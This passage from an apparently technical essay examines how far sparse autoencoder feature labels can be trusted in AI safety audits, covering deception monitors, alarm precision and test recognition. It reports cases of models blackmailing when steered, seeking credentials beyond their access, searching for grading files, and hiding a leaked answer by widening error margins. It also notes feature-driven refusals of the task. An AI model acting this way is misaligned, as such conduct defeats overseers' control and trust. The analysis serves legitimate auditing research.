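The first method, called the logit lens, lists the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most if it reaches the output unchanged. The second method raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer then writes a label from the list of tokens.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered three features and asked a judge model which set of texts matched a given label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of Gemma SAEs, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels from activating texts, compared with 57% and 55% with the two kinds of output label. Input labels therefore carry some information about a feature's effects, and output labels often fail to predict them. Input labels usually did better on a test of which texts activate the feature.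 Prompts built from output labels also activated some features that had seemed never to be active, including 62% of such features in one type of SAE and 9% in another.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often one feature is informative on both sides. Their input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. For the output score, they steered the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

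$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}},\qquad P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p.$$

Among 6,800 features from two Gemma models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One early feature is active on the word "primary". Steering it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about primary things. A late feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero, yet steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

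A feature can have a correct input label and still get a low input score. For example, a feature could be active on every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, promote "fog", and score zero. Features in the middle layers had low input and output scores, which may only mean that single tokens describe those features badly.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. On the AxBench steering test, part of that gain comes from comparing their filtered features with another team's results. Filtering their own features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

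Two studies found that a feature's input label often differs from its effect on the output, but is usually related to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output labels for 100 features by hand and found 41% similar and 13% unrelated. In the rest, the output label was more general or added a different aspect. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the input and output meanings differed for 70.7% of 215 features. Most of these differences are mild. For example, a feature active on "tourism" promoted Malibu and Kauai, which few readers of the label would find surprising. Only 7% had no established connection, such as a feature active on "progress" that promoted British words like "whilst". Both studies counted only features whose input and output labels had passed tests, so the share of misleading labels among all features could be higher.

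### Similar features with different effects

A list of promoted tokens can also fail to distinguish features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Both activate most strongly on text about green in computer code, and both promote words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the question asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

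The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group from most to least likely to have the effect. It scored 0.457 from the top texts alone, where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and 0.5 is the score for random ordering. Adding promoted tokens improved this only to 0.446, while adding the later features each candidate connects to improved it to 0.381. With all three, it scored 0.355. The groups were deliberately difficult, but an auditor who searches for a word also gets similar features. In a test that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an opportunity to commit blackmail, only one of several "desperation" features made it do so when steered. That feature was connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it.

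The hex example also shows why an intervention with no effect doesn't prove that a feature does nothing. The experimenter may have measured the wrong output, as researchers did when they looked only at an image classifier's overall accuracy. Other features may also compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features by steering them in the negative direction. The model could still write a tomato soup recipe when any one was suppressed, but when all three were, it kept the recipe's layout and filled parts of it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs across all prompts, compared with none of 360 for five other sets of three features, though those sets damaged the text in other ways.

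### Ablation damage from one dominant direction

A large ablation effect can also mislead. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activations are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variation lies along one direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs often rebuild this direction from several features with little meaning of their own.

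Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the dominant direction and $\mathbf{o}$ another at right angles to it. An SAE could learn one feature for $\mathbf{v}$, or it could learn two "tiles":

$$\mathbf{d}_1=0.3\,\mathbf{v}+0.95\,\mathbf{o},\qquad \mathbf{d}_2=0.3\,\mathbf{v}-0.95\,\mathbf{o}.$$

When both are equally active, the $\mathbf{o}$ parts cancel and only $\mathbf{v}$ remains. If an experimenter removes the first tile, nothing cancels the second tile's $-\mathbf{o}$, which leaves a large amount of $-\mathbf{o}$ that was never in the model's activity. The model's predictions get much worse, so the tile looks important. In four models, removing only the parts of the top features outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, as this explanation predicts.

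Another training run can produce a different $\mathbf{o}$, so the tiles rarely recur. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Four other models gave similar results. Someone who labelled the features with the largest ablation effects would mostly be labelling features specific to one training run.

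The problem is serious but limited. Tiles make up only about 1% of features, and across all features, more important ones were slightly more likely to recur. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. SAEs that penalize the size of activations were largely unaffected, because tiles need larger activations than a single feature along $\mathbf{v}$. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs had such a penalty, so tiles are unlikely to explain the bridge results. For SAEs that limit only the number of active features, researchers can remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%.

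### Structure of the data or of the computation

An SAE learns only from activations, so besides tiles it can learn features that have clear labels but no separate role in the model's computation. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could learn two colour features and two shape features, with two active for each object, or one feature for each colour-shape combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, for the same reason it favours absorption.

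The label "blue square" would then have perfect precision and sensitivity, although no later layer uses blue squares as a category. Ablation would not reveal the mistake either, because removing the feature would damage the model's answers about both colour and shape, as we would expect from the label. To detect the mistake, an experimenter would have to remove the colour part alone and check whether the answers about shape were unaffected.

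Guo and colleagues prove a related limit. Let $F$ be the model's output as a function of its activity, and let $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ be a direction at right angles to every difference between the activities observed so far. Take any observed activity $\mathbf{x}_1$ and define a second function:

$$F_\zeta(\mathbf{x})=F(\mathbf{x})+\boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_1)$$

The added term is zero for every observed activity, so the two functions give identical outputs on all the data. But if an intervention adds $\mathbf{u}$ to the activity, its effects under the two functions differ by $\boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot\mathbf{u}$, which can be any number if $\mathbf{u}$ has a part outside the observed directions. In that case, analyzing those activations and outputs cannot show even whether the effect is positive or negative. Guo's team worked with groups of at most eleven prompts, where interventions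 nearly always have a part outside the observed directions. A much larger collection might cover every direction, and then the proof would not apply.

The proof also suggests an answer, because researchers can do more than observe the model. They can compute gradients, intervene, or study its weights. Liu and Deng compared a feature's encoder weights with the model's input tokens and its decoder direction with the output tokens, without running any text through the model. By their criteria, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promote a coherent set of words, though the share depends on their thresholds. They then paired such features in Gemma and Llama with others that were active at the same position but had no such set of words. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating the first feature had a larger effect on its predicted word than ablating the second.

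This method reveals little about features whose effects don't appear as words, such as those that change which earlier tokens the model attends to. Interpreting weights also requires examples, because knowing that a component separates A from B doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know what A and B are.

### Labels that join both kinds of evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues got their best results by combining activating texts with both kinds of output evidence. Liu, Li and colleagues go further with an AI agent called DAFI, which writes an input label, an output label and a sentence connecting them. It checks the input label on texts that should activate the feature and near misses that shouldn't, and the output label on the tokens that steering promotes or suppresses. If a part fails, the agent gathers more evidence and revises that part. The process uses about 760,000 language-model tokens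 per feature.

The sentence connecting the two lists of words is the least secure part. Liu and colleagues link a feature active on "alone" to "horrible" and "disgusting" by saying that isolation evokes negative feelings. A language model judges whether such links are supported, and its scores agree well with those of two researchers. But people are also good at finding a story to connect such lists, so the researchers may accept the same unsupported links as the model.

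A cheaper proposal comes from *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, the forum post whose own labels scored near chance. It sorts features before labelling them:

| Type | Where the common theme appears | How to label it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | At or just before the most active token | Word counts or a small model |
| Output | Just after the most active token | Word counts or a small model |
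| Cross | Only in the text before and after taken together | A leading language model |
| Obscure | Nowhere obvious | A person |

To sort a feature, software would take the same stretch of text from each of its $K$ top examples, turn each stretch $w_j$ into an embedding $E(w_j)$, and average the similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos\big(E(w_j),E(w_k)\big)$$

A high score before the peak would suggest an input feature such as "Dallas", and a high score after it would suggest an output feature such as "say a capital". The author has not tested the procedure. It also still relies on top examples, and "output" here means only that certain words tend to follow the peak. A feature could be active before the names of capitals without making the model more likely to write one, so confirming that it is an output feature would still require an intervention.

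For the second green feature, a label that included such a test might be "active on green in code; inhibiting it changes hex colour codes, but not the answer about grass". The label should also give the strength of the intervention, since the same feature might have a different effect at another strength.

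## What labels can and cannot carry in a safety audit

Safety auditors look for signs that a model deceives people, evades restrictions or hides what it can do. They can't fully test the labels of millions of features, so they often begin with little more than a feature's label and a few top-activating examples. That may be enough to decide which transcripts to read, but it is much less adequate as evidence of whether the model is lying.

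### Finding features by name

An auditor who searched the labels of Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE for signs of scheming would find "Treacherous turns" and "Biding time / hiding strength". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI cooperates while weak and turns on people once it is strong. But the top examples that Templeton and colleagues print for "Treacherous turns" are about people and companies. One describes a bait-and-switch in a company takeover, and another warns that a prosecutor need not keep a promise. Several examples for "Biding time / hiding strength" are lines of dialogue about revenge. The labels are reasonable summaries of these texts, but their wording suggests a connection with AI that the examples don't have.

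Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of features for lying and similar behavior. A model can represent lies without being able to lie convincingly, and it can have that ability without using it. They also consider the features unsurprising, because the training text contains many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. A model needs to represent lying to predict that text, so even an honest model would have a feature for it. Knowing when the feature is active is more useful than knowing that it exists.

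In its own searches, the team usually gave the model a set of prompts about a concept and kept the features that were active on every prompt and inactive on contrasting prompts. It rarely started from labels, but used them afterwards to read the resulting list more quickly. This order helps auditors because a badly labelled feature can still appear on the list. However, anyone who then picks out the features with interesting labels is relying on the labels again.

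### How Anthropic has used labels in audits

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5System Card*, from September 2025, describes how the company tested the model before release, including what it believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internal activity. Researchers compared an early version from the later stages of training with the final model, and listed the features whose average activation had risen most. A language model labeled most of the features and people labeled selected ones, using texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes.

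On a set of invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, the feature whose activation had risen most was labeled "Fake or suspicious content". The increase suggested that the model had become better at detecting tests, or that detecting them had become more important to it. The label could not establish either, because a feature for suspicious content might respond to the wrongdoing described in a scenario rather than to signs that the scenario was invented.

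The researchers therefore suppressed ten features and four other directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Without suppression, the model said it was being tested in over 80% of 100 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model say this less often, and suppressing some of them raised misbehaviour, to 8% or 9% at most. Suppressing ten random features reduced these remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so the effects of the chosen directions did not come only from disturbing the model.

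The meaning of those directions is less certain. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction could combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, so that suppressing it would cause misbehaviour simply by weakening that tendency. The company thinks this is less likely, partly because the features' top examples don't seem to be about ethics. But top examples can't rule out weaker activations on ethical subjects, so this part of the argument relies on the kind of label that the experiment was meant to test.

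Labels need checking even when a person has written them. In another result from the card, the feature that had risen most on scenarios about financial crime was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". It may respond to role-play more generally, or to something else that the scenarios share with the texts used to label it.

Labels helped explain an incident involving Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. During a test, an early version of the model searched the web and received invented news reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The user could not see the search results. The model left the reports out and wrote a summary from what it already knew.

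Anthropic examined the transcript with an SAE of about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injections (instructions planted in text to hijack a model) was active on the search results. Other features active before and during the answer had labels such as "ignoring prompt injections", "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations". The labels suggested that the model represented the reports as an attack and its silence about them as concealment.

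The researchers checked this without the SAE by having the model continue the transcript in the user's voice or write an analysis of it. Many continuations described the reports as fabricated or planted, which supports the first suggestion. Twelve of the 30 analyses mentioned that the omission could be seen as uncooperative or deceptive. This supports the second suggestion less strongly, because a model can recognise that an answer might look deceptive without having represented it that way while writing it.

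The same audit tracked a feature labelled "fraud/deception". Its top examples were about scams, often by someone using a false identity, and the feature promoted words such as "fake" and "disguise". It was also active when a user asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic found this somewhat concerning and could not rule out that the model represented the role-play as deceptive.

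A less worrying possible explanation is that the feature responds to assumed identities in general, with scams as its strongest examples. "Fraud/deception" would then be too narrow a label, and activity during role-play would be expected. Testing the feature on texts about actors in a play and about a seller who lies under her own name would help separate the two explanations. If the feature were active on the actors but not on the seller, "assumed identity" would be the better label.

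Later system cards treat labelled features as one source of evidence among several. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among its tools for investigating behaviour, alongside methods that trace influence through the model or describe its activity in words. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that analyses of the model's internals indicated it was aware that some reckless actions were transgressive. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places such analyses in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

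### One feature as an alarm

An auditor might also use a feature to monitor a large number of transcripts. Suppose that 100 transcripts in a million are deceptive, and that a "deception" feature triggers an alarm whenever its highest activation in a transcript passes a threshold. If 60% of the deceptive transcripts and 1% of the others trigger it, there will be 60 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. With $\pi$ for the share of transcripts that are deceptive, $s$ for sensitivity and $a$ for the share of other transcripts that trigger the alarm, the precision is

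$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)a}=\frac{60}{60+9{,}999}\approx 0.6\%.$$

The alarm is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, because a flagged transcript is about 60 times as likely to be deceptive as a random one. But only about 1 in 168 flagged transcripts is deceptive, so a flag is poor evidence that any particular transcript is deceptive.

Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more deception. To see how much, suppose that the highest activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The figures above then put the average for deceptive transcripts 2.58 standard deviations higher than for the others, which gives the following results:

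| Share of other transcripts that trigger the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Deceptive transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% | 10 |
| 1% | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% | 40 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 70 |
| 0.01% | 13 | 100 | 11% | 87 |

Even the strictest threshold produces about eight false alarms for every true one, and it misses most of the deceptive transcripts. To catch 60 deceptive transcripts while half of its alarms are correct, the alarm could flag only about one in 16,700 non-deceptive transcripts.

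Anthropic used an alarm of this kind, described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They found most of these features using pairs of contrasting texts. They then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

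If the sampled transcripts resemble the calibration set, such a rule flags about 1% of them for each feature, whatever the feature represents. It flags longer transcripts more often because they give a feature more chances to reach a high value. If tokens were independent, it would flag a transcript ten times as long as those used for calibration about 10% of the time. Monitoring more features also increases the share of transcripts flagged. If 50 features triggered independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged for at least one of them.

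Anthropic treated a flag as a reason to examine a transcript further, not as proof of concerning behaviour. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing a character who invokes it. It then filtered the remaining groups for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

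Suppose a review like this, in the invented example, keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 54 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about a third of the remaining transcripts are deceptive. This is a large improvement, but it requires the reviewer's errors to differ from the feature's. If the feature activates on role-play and the reviewer also mistakes role-play for deception, many more false alarms will remain. The review also can't find the 40 deceptive transcripts that never triggered the alarm.

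The incidents that the alarm found differ in how much the evidence for them depends on the label. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. The label drew attention to the transcript, but the transcript shows the search commands, so the finding would hold even if the label were wrong.

In the other case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround. The transcript shows the workaround, but only the feature supports Anthropic's statement that the model represented it as morally wrong. If the feature were also active on apologies for harmless mistakes, that statement would be too strong.

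### How well features predict misbehaviour

Many real alarms may perform worse than the invented one. Anthropic tested whether the activity of four main features for recognising tests in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could predict the model's behaviour, using ten answers to each of the 100 scenarios. The features were modestly good at identifying answers in which the model said it was being tested. Among the other answers, they distinguished misbehaviour from good behaviour only weakly, though better than chance. They did worse when the researchers used only the prompts.

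These features were not supposed to represent misbehaviour, so the test doesn't show how well a feature for deception would do. It also doesn't show how well features detect harmful intent in a user's request, which is a different task. It does show that suppressing a feature can change behaviour even if the feature explains little of the ordinary variation in that behaviour.

Even a feature that represents risky behaviour can be hard to use as a warning. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic strengthened a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less, often because it declared the task unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary means instead.

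Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative connotation. A moderate activation can make the action more salient and so more likely, while a strong one can lead to a refusal. If natural activations work the same way as steering, a strong activation could come before the model either takes the action or avoids it. Anthropic also found that features' effects often changed during training, so an auditor can't assume that an effect measured in one version of a model still holds in the next, even if the feature is active on the same texts.

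Researchers with enough marked examples can use a linear probe instead. Anthropic used probes built from contrasting prompts to measure whether Mythos Preview recognised tests without saying so. It also used an "activation verbalizer", a model trained to describe another model's activity in words. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details, but considers a concept well supported if it appears consistently across several tokens.

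Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports results from a tool of this kind. The tool's descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Without the second figure, the 26% might only mean that the tool often mentions tests. Ordinary coding requests would be a closer comparison, because benchmark problems differ from conversations in many ways besides being tests.

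### Searching among millions of labels

Auditors who read all the active features in a transcript have a further problem, because a large enough set of labels will nearly always include some that sound alarming. Suppose that one label in 1,000 suggests deception, violence or a desire for power, and that features are active independently of one another. The probability that at least one of $N$ active features has such a label is

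$$1-(1-0.001)^N.$$

If one feature in 1,000 has an alarming label and features activate independently, a token with 300 active features, the upper limit on Claude 3 Sonnet's average, has a 26% chance of activating at least one with an alarming label. A long transcript might activate 5,000 different features, including about five with alarming labels on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99.3%. Real features are not independent, so a transcript about cooking may activate fewer features with alarming labels and one about a crime novel many more. But an auditor who reports only the most alarming label will have something to report about almost any transcript.

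Templeton and colleagues asked a model innocuous questions about itself and removed the features that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included some for destructive AI, entrapment, consciousness, and ghosts or spirits. The team warned that a feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals. The model might use it, for example, to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless.

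The control question was a sensible precaution, but it removes only features related to questions in general. The remaining features might represent this model's view of itself, or they might be active on any discussion of an AI assistant. Asking the model the same questions about an AI in a story would help distinguish these possibilities.

Testing many features at once produces false positives, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. Suppose an auditor compares deceptive and honest transcripts on 32,000 features and accepts any difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time. About 1,600 features will pass even if none of them is related to deception.

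Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the selected features that are false positives. The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable that imitates the feature's correlations with the others but contains no extra information about the property of interest. A classifier then receives the real features and the knockoffs together. If it gives feature $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its knockoff the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the feature's score is

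$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. For a target rate $q$, the method selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\})}\le q.$$

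Enkhbayar tried this on 512 features of the small model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews marked as positive or negative. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 features. The formula adds one to the number of features on the negative side before dividing by 129, so it allowed at most 11 of them (12/129 is 9.3%, while 13/129 is just over 10%). If the method's assumptions hold, at most about 13 of the 129 should be false positives on average, though a single run can have more.

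The method limits false selections but not misses, so its results don't support the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. A relevant feature can go unselected because its effect is small or because another feature carries the same information. The 10% guarantee on false selections is also less secure because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian approximation, which is a doubtful fit for SAE activations, most of which are exactly zero.

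The method would be difficult to use for rare dangers. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 of 32,768 features (1.6%) with the highest average activation, to have enough data for the estimates. A feature active in one transcript in 10,000 would probably have been dropped before the test. The method also needs texts that someone has already marked, and an auditor with enough marked deceptive transcripts could train a probe on them instead. Even a correctly selected feature may have the wrong label, since the method never uses the label's words.

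False discovery control is still useful in the first stage of an audit because it gives the auditor a defensible list of features to examine and an estimate of how many are there by chance. An auditor without marked texts could at least report how many features were searched and run the same search on harmless transcripts, to show how surprising the result is.

### Hypotheses and certificates

If an auditor uses a label to suggest a hypothesis, other evidence can expose a mistake. With the fake search results, the researchers could compare the hypothesis they drew from the labels with what the model wrote about the transcript, so a mistaken label would mainly have wasted their time. An auditor relies much more on the same label when using a feature's inactivity to certify that something is absent, because then nothing prompts anyone to look further.

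An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on another problem, it wrote a search query so broad that the answer appeared in the results. It then submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic notes that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, and says this suggests the leak was an accident.

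How strongly silence supports that conclusion depends on the features' sensitivity. Suppose that before checking the features, an auditor thinks the query is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. If concerning features would be active on 60% of deliberate queries and 1% of accidental ones, then

$$P(\text{deliberate}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{0.5\times0.40}{0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.99}\approx 29\%.$$

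The lack of active cheating features before the answer appeared makes an accident more likely, but far from certain. If these features were active in 95% of deliberate queries, the probability that this query was deliberate would drop to about 5%. In Anthropic's favour, features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, so the SAE could represent cheating. However, detecting a leaked answer in the text may be easier than detecting a plan to obtain one.

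The Sonnet 4.5 card reports a similar result more cautiously. Its comparison of early and final versions of the model found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight". The comparison would also miss a tendency to deceive that was equally strong in the early version, because its features would not have changed.

An auditor may also find no suitable label anywhere in the SAE. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* examined how much to infer from this. It compared 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the SAE with 1 million features against the list for the SAE with 34 million. Only 7 had a related feature in the second list. Those for biological weapons and terrorist attacks did, but those for phishing, betrayal and spying did not. The post concluded that SAEs do not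 find a consistent set of features, and that whether they find an important one might depend on chance.

A commenter replied that the published lists were probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that the larger SAE contained counterparts for at least some of the missing features. The author agreed that this was plausible, but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the features, since some pairs matched so neatly. The main text of Anthropic's paper supports the commenter. It describes two features of the larger SAE, one for scam emails and one for treacherous turns, and the top examples for the second are about broken promises. These would probably count as counterparts for phishing and betrayal by the loose standard the post used for its seven matches, which would raise the total to 9 of 22.

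Another reply was that many of the 34 million features were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. About 65% were dead, compared with 2% in the smaller SAE. That still leaves almost 12 million working features, over 11 times as many as in the smaller SAE, so dead features can't easily explain the missing ones. A third commenter recommended training SAEs on many texts about the concepts that matter.

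The tally is therefore weak evidence about how many features recur. Running the same texts about spying or betrayal through both SAEs would test recurrence better than comparing two lists of labels. But the tally shows that an auditor can't treat a published list of labels as an inventory of what a model represents. A missing label may mean that the SAE has no such feature, that several narrower features cover the concept, or that someone named the feature differently.

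To certify that a concept is absent, an auditor would need to know how often the features miss it. Even if the features detected deception in all 100 known deceptive transcripts in a test, their true sensitivity could still be 97%. That estimate would also apply only to deception similar to that in the test. A model that had learned a new way to deceive might not activate the same features, and feature absorption could keep a general deception feature from activating on a specific kind of lie. At present, an inactive feature can lower an auditor's suspicion, but the auditor still needs to test what the model does.

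### A checklist for auditors

- Read examples from the whole range of activation, including harmless texts. "Fraud/deception" was active on ordinary role-play.
- Measure how often the feature triggers on ordinary transcripts of similar length. A rate of 1% produced 9,999 false alarms for 60 true ones.
- Report how many features were searched, and repeat the search on control texts. With 5,000 active features, an alarming label is almost guaranteed.
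- Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the label. The search for scoring files is visible in the transcript, but the "guilt" about emptying files is not.
- Test the feature's effect at several strengths and in the current version of the model. Strengthening "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse.
- Measure sensitivity before treating silence as evidence. With a sensitivity of 60%, a silent feature still left a 29% chance that the query was deliberate.
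- Don't treat a missing label as a missing concept. The tally counted phishing and betrayal as missing, although the paper describes similar features elsewhere.
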